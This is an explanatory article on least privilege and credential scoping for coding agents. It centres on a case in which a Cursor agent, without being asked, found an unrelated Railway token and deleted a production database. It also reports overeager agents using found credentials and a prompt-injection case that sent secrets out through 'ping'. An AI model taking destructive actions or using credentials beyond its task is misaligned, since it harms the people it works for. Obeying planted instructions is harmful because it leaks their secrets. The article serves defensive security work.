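# Credential scoping and least privilege for coding agents on production infrastructure

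## Coding agents, credentials and least privilege: the background

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and call services to do software work. Developers run these agents on their own machines and in the systems that build and release software. Both places tend to contain credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that a service accepts as proof that a request is authorized. Credential scoping means limiting what each credential permits. It is one application of least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only while it needs them. The principle dates from a time when engineers could tell what a program would do by reading it, which they cannot do with a coding agent.

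### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact a database on its own. The program around the model, called the harness, does these things for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's version works. The harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running the command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes any requested call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

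The shell matters most here of a coding agent's tools, because an agent can use it to do most of what a person at the same keyboard can do. The inputs to Codex's shell tool include a command, a working directory and a time limit. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the agent can run any command its user could run, including build tools, package managers and scripts.

Whatever a command prints, including error messages, is added to the prompt from which the model writes its next command. If the agent prints a configuration file that contains a database password, the password becomes part of the prompt. If a user asks for a fix to some failing tests and the first test run ends with a refused database connection, the model's next command might restart the database, edit an address in a settings file or look for another password, though the user chose none of these actions when making the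 request.

In this loop, the model only proposes a command, so the harness can apply a rule or ask a person before running it. The service that receives the resulting request can also apply its own rule, which applies even if the harness allows every command.

### How a command carries a token to a service

Suppose the agent needs a list of the databases in a company's cloud account. The model might propose this command:

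```
curl --header "Authorization: Bearer $CLOUD_TOKEN" "$CLOUD_API/databases"
```

The program `curl` sends web requests. Before it starts, the shell replaces `$CLOUD_TOKEN` with the string that the machine stores under that name, and `$CLOUD_API` with the cloud provider's address. The provider receives a request to read the list of databases, with a header containing the word "Bearer" and the token. It checks that the token is valid and permits listing databases, then sends the list back. Adding `--request DELETE` and the name of a database would send the same token with an instruction to destroy that database, and the provider would delete it only if the token permitted that.

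*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a technical standard for the web, defines a "bearer" token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving control of a separate cryptographic key. The provider in the example therefore cannot tell whether a person typed the command, a nightly script ran it or a model wrote it. The request also carries a network address and the name of the sending program, but an agent on a developer's laptop shares both with the developer. Static API keys, the long-lived secrets that many services issue to programs, have the same limitation. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the receiving service cannot distinguish a call the agent was meant to make from one made by a compromised program or induced by an attacker's text.

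Jones and Hardt concluded that bearer tokens need protection from disclosure in storage and in transit. That is harder to ensure when the agent itself reads the storage. However, an issuer can make a token less powerful by limiting its scope and lifetime. The sample token in the standard, for example, expires after 3,600 seconds.

### Authentication, authorization and the two environments

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines what the requester may do. The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) already distinguished the two, defining "authenticate" as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request and "authorize" as granting access to certain information.

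The error codes that web services return show the difference. Under Jones and Hardt's standard, a service that receives an expired or revoked token should return code 401 with the error "invalid_token". If the token is valid but lacks the privileges the request needs, the service should return 403 with "insufficient_scope". Confusingly, the official label for 401 is "Unauthorized", although it reports a failure of authentication. The standard allows a program that gets a 401 to request a new token and try again. An ordinary program would go back to the one issuer it is set up to use, but an agent with a shell can look for a token in many other places.

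A service that receives a bearer token treats possession of it as proof of identity and reads the caller's permissions from it. The request does not show whether the person who set the task wanted this action. Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request, and that the model's choice to call a tool is not itself an authorization decision.

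The same gap affects the separation between production and staging. Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is a copy for testing. Developers expect to break staging now and then, because they can rebuild it. The technical differences may be as small as an address, a database name and a set of credentials. In the command above, the value behind `$CLOUD_API` could be the only difference. If one token works in both environments, the safety of customers' data depends on the agent naming the right environment every time. With separate tokens, the production service rejects a staging token. Mistakes in production are also harder to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it so that the user can rewind, but Anthropic warns that these checkpoints do not cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

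### Least privilege and blast radius

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers. The sixth, least privilege, says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017) still used this wording in *Principles*, showing a facsimile of the original page to a computer security class at the University of California San Diego.

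Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors. They put less emphasis on deliberate attack than one might expect. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces unintended interactions among them and leaves fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse. Under another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, a system should start from no access and list what it permits. A mistake in that list tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

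Least privilege limits what engineers now call the blast radius, the most damage that one wrong action or one misused credential could do. Because it is a worst case, it does not depend on how likely the wrong action is. Somebody who misuses a token that can only list the databases of one staging project learns a few names, but with an administrator's token for the whole account they might delete every database in it and any backups the account holds. Both tokens work equally well for listing staging databases, so a developer watching the agent do that job would see no difference between them until something went wrong.

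### Four causes of a harmful action

In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* set out four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeagerness. The agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find or deleting something in the way. Anthropic's internal log of such behaviour includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database.

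An honest mistake looks similar from outside, but the agent has misjudged the blast radius by treating a shared resource as a test resource, or somebody else's branch as its own.

In a prompt injection attack, an adversary plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output to divert the agent from the user's task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with Claude Code in which a code file contained a malicious prompt to read secrets, such as API keys, from a settings file and send them out with `ping`, a command for testing network connections. The harness required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its list of harmless commands included `ping`. The secrets were sent out in the address lookup that `ping` makes first.

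The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests each model for misalignment before release.

These causes are harder to tell apart in a log than in theory. Anthropic's records include an agent that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. Anthropic counts this as overeagerness, but "misinterpreting" sounds at least as much like an honest mistake. The command would have been the same in either case, or if a planted comment had suggested it.

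A remedy aimed at a single cause works only if the diagnosis is right. Filtering out hostile text does nothing about an overeager agent with a clean prompt, and an attacker won't be stopped by clearer labels on test systems. Anthropic's answer is to block the action itself, which works whatever the cause. Anthropic says this when explaining a classifier, a second model that reviews proposed actions, but that classifier still has to determine what the user authorized. A permission check at the service doesn't. If a token cannot delete databases, the deletion fails regardless of why the agent tried it.

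A little arithmetic makes the argument exact. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the probabilities that a given action is harmful through each of the four causes, counting each harmful action once, and let *B* be the blast radius, the largest loss any single action could inflict. Then:

expected loss ≤ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄) × *B*

Nobody has good estimates of the four probabilities, especially for future models. But reducing *B* lowers the ceiling regardless of how the risk divides among the causes.

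The ceiling matters most against an attacker, who would look for the most destructive command available, whereas a mistaken agent will seldom hit on it. In the inequality, *B* has to cover every credential the agent can reach, because a narrow token achieves little if an administrator's token is stored in the next folder. Some tasks also need dangerous permissions. An agent migrating a production database must be able to alter it, and least privilege cannot remove that part of the risk.

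### Why an agent differs from a script

Engineers have long applied least privilege to automated programs. Someone who writes a nightly backup script can read it, list the requests it makes and issue a token that permits only those. Surapani and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a service account, a login for a program, which runs stable code against predefined resources. An agent, however, chooses its tools while it runs, and untrusted output from one step influences its decisions at the next.

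Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. The developer of an Android app picks permissions from a fixed set, and an analyst can check the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes new ones as it goes. Their example uses GitLab, a site where developers keep and discuss code. A user tells an agent in a web browser to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The least-privilege policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would block everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent now needs to read the issue and no longer needs to write. Nobody could have written the first policy before hearing the first request, and the second request makes that policy obsolete.

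Updating the policy is also difficult. The system could clear the agent's context and derive new permissions from the new request, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to derive permissions while the prompt contains text from untrusted sources. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this as an open research problem.

Coding tasks are often vaguer than the GitLab one. "Fix the failing tests" doesn't specify any resources. The agent may need to read a log, install a package or query the staging database, and no one can tell which until the tests have run once. A team can grant everything the agent might need, which creates a large blast radius, or it can grant little and widen the permissions on request, with repeated interruptions. Even before the first test run, the team can set coarser limits without predicting each step. For example, a token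 with broad access to staging and none to production allows most ways of fixing a test.

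## How agents come to hold production credentials

A staging-only token protects production only if the agent cannot also reach a production token. Often it can, even though nobody decided to give it access.

### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is authority that a program has because of where it runs, without anyone granting it for the task. On an ordinary laptop, the operating system decides whether a program may open a file mainly by checking which user started the program. A text editor that a developer opens to correct one line could therefore also read her cloud keys. This rarely matters, because the editor's code contains no instruction to look for them. But a coding agent writes its commands as it works, and they run with the developer's rights, so one of them could read the keys.

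According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code launched with a rule that allowed reading files but required approval for writing, shell commands and network access. The sandbox Anthropic added later also allows reads. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a harmless-looking prompt to paste into Claude Code. The setup steps in the prompt included reading `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's command-line tool keeps its keys, and sending the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The exercise was a deliberate attack, so it is weak evidence about ordinary work, but it shows that Claude could get the key without anyone handing it over, because it could read a file that the employee could read.

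### Given, inherited and reachable credentials

How an agent came to hold a credential affects how to take it away. Somebody *gives* the agent a credential when they supply it for the agent to use, for example by typing a staging password into the request. The agent *inherits* a credential when its process receives one automatically from the program that started it. A credential is *merely reachable* when nobody supplied it for the agent's use and the agent would have to open a file or send a request to get it.

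An agent can use a merely reachable credential without searching for it, because some everyday tools look up saved credentials themselves. If an agent runs `aws s3 ls`, which lists a company's storage folders at Amazon, the tool finds the developer's saved keys, and the agent never has to open the file or see the key. `git push` can use a saved GitHub login in the same way. Some agents do also search for credentials.

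### Environment variables and project files

An environment variable is a named value that the shell holds for other programs, like `$CLOUD_TOKEN` in the earlier `curl` example. The `export` command passes a variable to the shell's child processes, which are the programs the shell starts. *Unleashing Chaos*, a research paper from the security company Trend Micro, notes that a developer can put `export` lines in `.profile`, a file in the home directory, so that the variables are available after every login. The harness is a child of the shell, and the commands it runs are children of the harness. If a developer adds a production token to `.profile` in March for one deployment, the token can therefore reach an agent she starts in June. The paper criticizes passing secrets to containers (isolated packages of running software) through environment variables, because every child process gets a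 copy. A harness can remove variables before it runs a command, but it has to identify which ones contain secrets.

Many applications read their settings from a file called `.env` in the project folder. A typical line contains a database's address and password. A tool called direnv uses a similar file, `.envrc`, and loads its variables into the shell when the developer enters the folder. An agent started from that shell inherits those variables, and it can read `.env` like any other project file. Developers usually tell Git, which tracks versions of their code, to ignore `.env`. That helps keep the file off GitHub, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading the file on disk.

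Sonar's *Your Secrets Are Leaking to AI Coding Agents* describes a test of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, in which a security researcher planted a fake API key and database password in a `.env` file. Both appeared unredacted in the traffic when Grok Build uploaded the whole repository to cloud storage. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in the problem, but the test is simple and easy to repeat.

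### Logins saved in the home directory

Command-line tools save logins so that people don't have to sign in for every command. Daily AI News' *I Moved a Folder* lists what malicious software packages have taken from developers' home directories:

- cloud keys from `~/.aws/credentials`
- the contents of `~/.ssh`, which holds keys for logging in to servers
- `.env` files from every project
- the shell's history of past commands, including any tokens typed into them
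- logins for Docker registries and Kubernetes, which store and run containers

An agent running under a developer's user account can open the same files as the developer. A passphrase on an SSH key offers limited protection, because many developers unlock the key once and leave it in memory with a helper program. Any program the developer runs can then use the key through that helper.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (2026) reports on a November 2026 study by Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security. In the study, nearly 30% of users on Amazon's access system, and of Google Cloud service accounts, had keys more than three years old.

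### Build pipelines and cloud machines

A build pipeline is a series of automated steps that tests a software change and often releases it. The release step has to log in to production, so the team stores the necessary secrets, such as a deployment key, with the pipeline service, which typically passes them to the job as environment variables. If the team adds an agent to repair failing builds, the agent runs as another step, and there may be no developer watching. The agent inherits the deployment key only if the team made it available to the whole job rather than just the release step.

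Cloud providers also let programs get credentials without a stored key. A customer assigns a role to a rented machine, and programs on that machine can request temporary credentials for the role from a special network address. Datadog recommends short-lived identities of this kind over permanent keys for programs that call AI models. Theft is less useful because a stolen credential soon expires, but an agent on the machine can request another one, so expiry does little to limit the agent while it runs. If the machine's role lets an application write to the production database, an agent that a developer starts there to investigate a bug can write to the database too, even if the developer only asked it to read the logs.

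### Tool servers, chats and session logs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A small program called an MCP server offers the agent tools such as a database search. The user lists the servers in a configuration file, often with their keys. When the agent calls a tool, the server uses the key, and the model doesn't need to see it. But if the agent can also open the configuration file, it can take the key and use it for anything the key permits. The agent could then delete a database table if the key allows deletion, even if the server offers only a search.

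Such keys also leak. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that MCP servers exposed over 24,000 of them in their first full year of adoption. GitGuardian knows the subject well, but it benefits from large numbers because it sells secret detection, including a product that searches developers' machines for secrets in tool configurations and agents' files.

Users also paste secrets into the conversation. In Sonar's example, a developer copies a failing request into the chat, including its key, to ask what is wrong with it. The key remains in the prompt for later steps, although she shared it to diagnose only one request. It may also remain in the session log if the harness saves one so that the user can resume the conversation. The same applies to any password that a command prints.

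Copies of such logs may exist outside the machine. In October 2026, Warp, which makes a terminal with a built-in agent, disclosed a breach that exposed agent logs. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists Warp among at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents that month.

People also paste secrets into workplace tools such as the chat service Slack and the issue tracker Jira. In GitGuardian's data, 28% of incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in places like these. An agent connected to these services could read a password that somebody posted there for a colleague years ago.

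### Secrets in saved approvals

Claude Code asks for permission before running most shell commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. A rule can be a pattern, such as one covering every command that begins with `npm test`, or a single exact command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows a sample rule with a complete `curl` command, including the access token in its header. If the command had referred to the token by a variable name, the rule would have contained only that name.

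A saved approval can therefore let every later session in the folder read a credential that somebody gave the agent for one command. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes finding 37 credentials in his settings while tidying up an MCP server entry. The developer in the Daily AI News account was moving a project to another folder when Claude Code warned him not to copy the settings file, because its approved commands contained database secrets in plain text.

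### What Apiiro counted

On 5 November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported finding 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public repositories, a count that covers more than the saved approvals in these files. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro first searched public GitHub for current copies of `settings.local.json`. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, of which 1,122, or about 1.1%, held at least one secret. Together these 1,122 held 1,379 distinct secrets. The total of 2,539 also includes secrets from older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams publish deliberately, and saved chat transcripts. A secret in a transcript need not have come from a "don't ask again" approval, though according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, most of the exposed secrets were in exact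 commands inside allow rules.

Apiiro identified secrets by their format and context and did not try to log in with them, as Menow's *Claude Code*, a French article on the study, points out. Some will have expired, but one organization that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live.

More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database. These included 379 database passwords and 122 powerful "service-role" keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. The full set also included 43 logins for public servers and 23 Amazon keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, whose projects may have no customers, but 63 organizations were also affected. The worst cases included a database vendor's cloud key with management access and the owner password for a medical-records app's database.

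Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's current models, and attributed it to the harness. A better model might write fewer secrets into its commands, but the harness would still save any it did write.

How the files became public is in dispute. When Claude Code creates one of these files, it tells Git to ignore it. But it puts that instruction in the user's own Git settings, so the instruction doesn't carry over when somebody copies the project to another computer. It also has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. According to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, argued that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand.

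Claude Code very likely wrote the rules that contained the secrets. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. The evidence on who published the rules is weaker. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit (a saved set of changes) that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file, but a user may have told Claude to commit everything in the folder.

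GitGuardian's count, published on 9 November, is much larger. It found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 repositories, and 5,343 of the credentials (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. The two counts are compatible, because Apiiro's main search covered files that were public in early November, while GitGuardian included everything developers had uploaded since January 2025. GitGuardian's monthly total fell by 92%, from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why. If Git is now ignoring the file more reliably, the secrets could still be on developers' disks, where agents can read them.

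The security firm Lakera had earlier searched npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages contained the settings file, and that 33 of those files held live credentials. That rate, about one file in 13, is much higher than Apiiro's but comes from a far smaller sample.

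Automated scanners miss many of these secrets. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Such tools look for recognizable formats, like the fixed prefix of a provider's keys, but a database password inside a command can be any ordinary word. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot reach a database password.

### Secrets in code more generally

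Saved approvals are a small part of a much older problem, the exposure of credentials in code. GitGuardian's 2026 report counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits, 34% more than the year before. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) reports that a scan of 7.25 million repositories on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, found 26,400 working credentials.

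Private code matters more for agents because most agents inside companies work on it. GitGuardian found that internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, presumably because developers feel safer there. An agent fixing a bug in such a repository may find a password in the files it reads.

GitGuardian also reports that commits written with Claude Code leak secrets at twice the usual rate. This doesn't establish that the agent causes the leaks. People who use Claude Code may be less experienced, or may build more applications that need API keys, and GitGuardian stresses the part people play in the leaks.

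### What an agent in an ordinary terminal could read

Suppose a developer at an online shop starts a coding agent from a terminal in the project folder, without a sandbox. She has not typed a request yet. Each item on her machine is one of the kinds described above.

| Place | What it holds | How the agent could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own environment | A production token from a past deployment | Inherits it from the shell |
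| `.env` in the project folder | The staging database password | Can read the file |
| `~/.aws/credentials` | Keys to the company's Amazon account | Can read the file, or run a tool that uses it |
| `~/.ssh` | Keys to the shop's servers | Can read the files, or use a key she has unlocked |
| Kubernetes settings | A login to the system running the live shop | Can read the file, or run a tool that uses it |
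| Shell history | A password she typed last year | Can read the file |
| MCP configuration | The key of a database search tool | Can call the tool, or read the file |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | A token in a saved approval | Can read the file |
| Earlier session logs | Whatever past commands printed | Can read the files |

None of these values is in the model's prompt yet. Running `printenv`, which lists the environment variables, would add the production token to the prompt, and an agent might well run it to find out why a test can't connect to a database. If the developer's first request is to fix a typo on the checkout page, the agent needs none of the nine items, yet the blast radius includes everything that the production token, the Amazon keys and the Kubernetes login permit.

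Real machines vary, and some tools keep their logins in the operating system's keychain, which can prompt the user before releasing a secret. Companies can check part of the list themselves. 1Password's *Create a developer secrets discovery report for your company*, for example, describes a disk scan that looks for unencrypted SSH keys and plaintext secrets in `.env` files. Such a scan would miss most of the other items on the list.

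### Why developers leave keys in reach

The simplest reason agents hold production credentials is that they need access to be useful. Anthropic says coding agents have limited usefulness without the user's files, shell and network. Many tasks also require a credential, and the developer often has to choose between using the key she already has and creating a narrower one.

Making a narrower key takes time, while the existing key works immediately. Somebody has to work out which permissions the task needs, get the right to issue the key, store it, and eventually replace it. Many services make this harder than it should be. In SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026), McDaniel explains that an API key combines authentication and authorization in a single string. That makes it difficult to let a program in while restricting what it may do, and by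 default the key doesn't expire.

Removing an old key can also be risky, because a forgotten program may still depend on it. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 64% of the working secrets GitGuardian found in public repositories in 2022 were still active in January 2026. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of causing an outage in production. I find that plausible for keys in daily use, but it can't explain every case, since some owners will never have learned of the leak or will have abandoned the project. GitGuardian also concedes that many of the secrets that still work give access to little of value.

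## What a token was made for and what it permits

A credential's effective scope is everything it permits, whatever purpose someone created it for. A developer may think of a token as "the one for custom domains", but unless the service limited the token to that purpose when issuing it, the purpose exists only in her memory or in a label. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small software company, lost its production database for several days because of the difference between a token's purpose and what it permitted.

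### Five dimensions of scope

A service can limit a token in five ways:

- **Operations:** which actions the token permits, such as reading, creating or deleting.
- **Resources:** which databases, projects or domains it reaches.
- **Environment:** production, staging or both. An environment is really a group of resources, but it deserves a line of its own because the two often contain things with the same names.
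- **Duration:** how long the token works.
- **Holder:** who can use it. A bearer token works for anyone, though some services accept one only from certain network addresses.

Cloudflare lets a customer set most of these at once. For one of its services, the customer chooses evaluate, read or write permission, applies it to the whole account or a single app, and can add an expiry time and a network address filter. The filter blocks someone who steals the token and uses it from another network, but it doesn't block an agent running on the owner's laptop.

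Limits on which operations a token can perform are fairly recent at some hosting companies. Before DigitalOcean (2024) introduced custom scopes, its personal tokens could either only read everything a team had or both read and change it.

Let *E* be the set of requests the service would accept with a given token, where each request has an operation, a resource, an environment, a time and a sender. Let *N* be the set of requests the job needs. The token is sufficient if *N* ⊆ *E*, but least privilege requires *E* = *N*. Doing the job tests only the first condition, so even if every domain command succeeds, *E* may still contain requests outside *N*.

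The blast radius depends on the most harmful request in *E*, not on the number of requests. Cutting a token's access from ten projects to one leaves the blast radius unchanged if the remaining project holds the only database that matters.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for rental businesses, mainly car rental firms. It kept its production database on Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

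On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It encountered a credential mismatch, which Crane doesn't describe further. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is the storage attached to a running service.

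The agent needed a Railway token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains (a company's own web addresses for its services) with Railway's command-line tool. The agent used the token to send a single `curl` request, which contained the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier but named no environment. Railway's API, the interface through which programs control its service, deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane, and also removed the volume's backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume.

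Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Monday 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

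### How good the evidence is

Crane is the only source for the staging task, the mismatch, the unrelated file and the token's purpose. His post reproduces the deletion command but no log of the agent's earlier steps.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete` on a production volume. He also says the token was account-scoped, the broadest type Railway issues, which Crane's post doesn't mention. Railway received the request itself, so it could confirm the deletion and the token's type without relying on Crane's word. It had less direct knowledge of where on the machine the agent found the token.

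The agent's motive is much less certain. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume through the API would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier or read Railway's documentation. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it as it writes any reply, by continuing a prompt, and this prompt ended with a user demanding an explanation for a disaster. It could well have produced something contrite and plausible whether or not that matched what had led to the command. The text also quotes a rule against destructive *git* commands as one the agent broke, though `volumeDelete` isn't a git command. A log of tool calls could confirm that the agent skipped the documentation, but not that it made the guess it described.

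At least one news report, LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026), states as fact that staging and production shared a storage volume. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe the loss of a production volume. The claim of sharing seems to come from the agent's remark that it hadn't checked whether the volume was shared. The two environments may have shared a volume, or the agent may have picked the wrong one.

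Reports also differ on the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, has a summary labelled as AI-generated that gives a "30-hour outage" and significant data loss. In Crane's post, 30 hours was the time since the deletion. His customers were working again by then, with gaps in their data. The deletion happened on 24 April. LatestLY shows Crane's post dated 25 April, and he wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and that 23 April was the day before it.

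The three-month-old backup was the newest copy that Crane could restore that weekend. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, but Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the recovery used. He says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, whereas Crane says it destroyed them. Railway responded by delaying the deletion of backups, which suggests that the problem went beyond the display.

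Abdelwahab says PocketOS has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware says the restoration was "apparently in full". Crane's post only relays a message from Railway's chief executive saying the company had recovered the data. The claim of a complete recovery therefore rests on Railway's word, though Crane had already contacted lawyers and had good reason to object if much was still missing.

### The dispute over responsibility

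Crane blames both Railway and Cursor, but Railway more. He writes that "every token is effectively root", meaning the Unix account with unrestricted access, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. He says that nothing warned him when he created his token, and that he would never have stored it had he known it could delete volumes. He complains that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, but that neither these nor the rules in the agent's prompt prevented the deletion. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

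Abdelwahab says the API carried out an authenticated caller's request, as it always had and as customers' deployment scripts rely on it to do. He calls the endpoint "legacy" and says it bypassed protections Railway had already built. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone who appears to be a member of staff explains more precisely that deletions in the dashboard already had a grace period, while the agent's request invoked a separate operation without one. The request went to the same path that Railway documents for its public API, under a slightly different domain name, so "legacy" shouldn't be taken to mean that the endpoint was hidden or forgotten.

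Another customer in that thread blamed PocketOS and thought users would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Few people could be sure they haven't left one, because keys are stored in so many places on a developer's machine.

### The tokens Railway offered in April 2026

Crane was wrong about two of his three dimensions. An older page, Railway's *Public API Reference*, was online on 5 January 2026 and already described project tokens that worked in only one environment of one project. The newer Railway's *Public API*, also online that January, listed four types:

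- an account token, which can do anything its owner may do, across all her resources and workspaces
- a workspace token, which reaches everything in one workspace (a group of projects, usually a team's)
- a project token, which reaches one environment in one project
- an OAuth token, which an outside application receives when a user agrees to give it certain permissions.

So an owner could limit a token by resource and by environment. But Crane was right that she couldn't choose which operations to allow for tokens she created in the dashboard. He was also right that users had asked for tighter limits. A user called pascal had started a forum thread about keys with restricted scope well before the incident.

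Crane's claim that nobody warned him is partly true. By January the documentation called the account token "the broadest scope" and told users not to share it. But Crane was talking about the screen where he made the token. Users get an account token there by selecting "No workspace", which somebody in a hurry could easily mistake for the option with the least access. Abdelwahab concedes that the screen didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest choice gave the token more access than the work required.

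He also says that the right scope existed, which is doubtful for this job. In *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, a user called seanbnu, whose command for adding a custom domain kept failing, was told that he was probably using a project token and that project tokens cannot attach custom domains. This is weak evidence, because the answer came from another customer who was guessing at the cause. If it is correct, PocketOS needed a broader token. The next broader one is the workspace token, and in *Access groups* Railway tells customers to treat it as equivalent to administrator access to the whole workspace.

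Even a project token that worked might not have saved the database. Custom domains usually belong to the live service, so PocketOS would have needed a token for production. In *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, a user report from September 2026, 0xsikipon writes that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes but not rename them. If that was also true in April, the agent could have sent the same request with a production project token and deleted the same data. The narrower token would have protected only the company's other projects and environments.

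For each dimension, the table compares the token with what the job required. Railway's API has separate operations to check, add, update and delete a custom domain, and the command-line version takes one domain and, optionally, the service to attach it to. The last column is based on these details.

| Dimension | Intended | Actual | Sufficient for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Add and remove custom domains | Everything the account's owner could do, including deleting volumes | Check, add, update and delete custom domains |
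| Resources | PocketOS's services | Everything in the account, in every workspace | The services that need the domains |
| Environment | Not stated, probably production | All environments | The one where those services run |
| Duration | Not stated | Long-lived | The few minutes the change takes |
| Holder | Someone at PocketOS using the command-line tool | Anyone who has the token | The person or program changing the domains |

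The actual token was too broad in every row, but the deletion was possible because of the first row, the operations it permitted. With a token that permitted only domain operations, the deletion would have failed even if the token had been account-wide, permanent and readable by every agent in the company. Its holder could still have taken PocketOS's web addresses offline, which would have been bad but fixable. Limits on operations were feasible at the time, since DigitalOcean had offered them for two years. Northflank's *Delete volume* documents a similar arrangement at another hosting platform, where deleting a volume requires a specific permission.

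### What Railway changed

Railway first changed how it handled deletions. Its API had run `volumeDelete` immediately, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Within days of the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to all API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups. With these changes, PocketOS could have restored the volume itself instead of waiting a weekend for Railway, but the token would still have been able to delete it.

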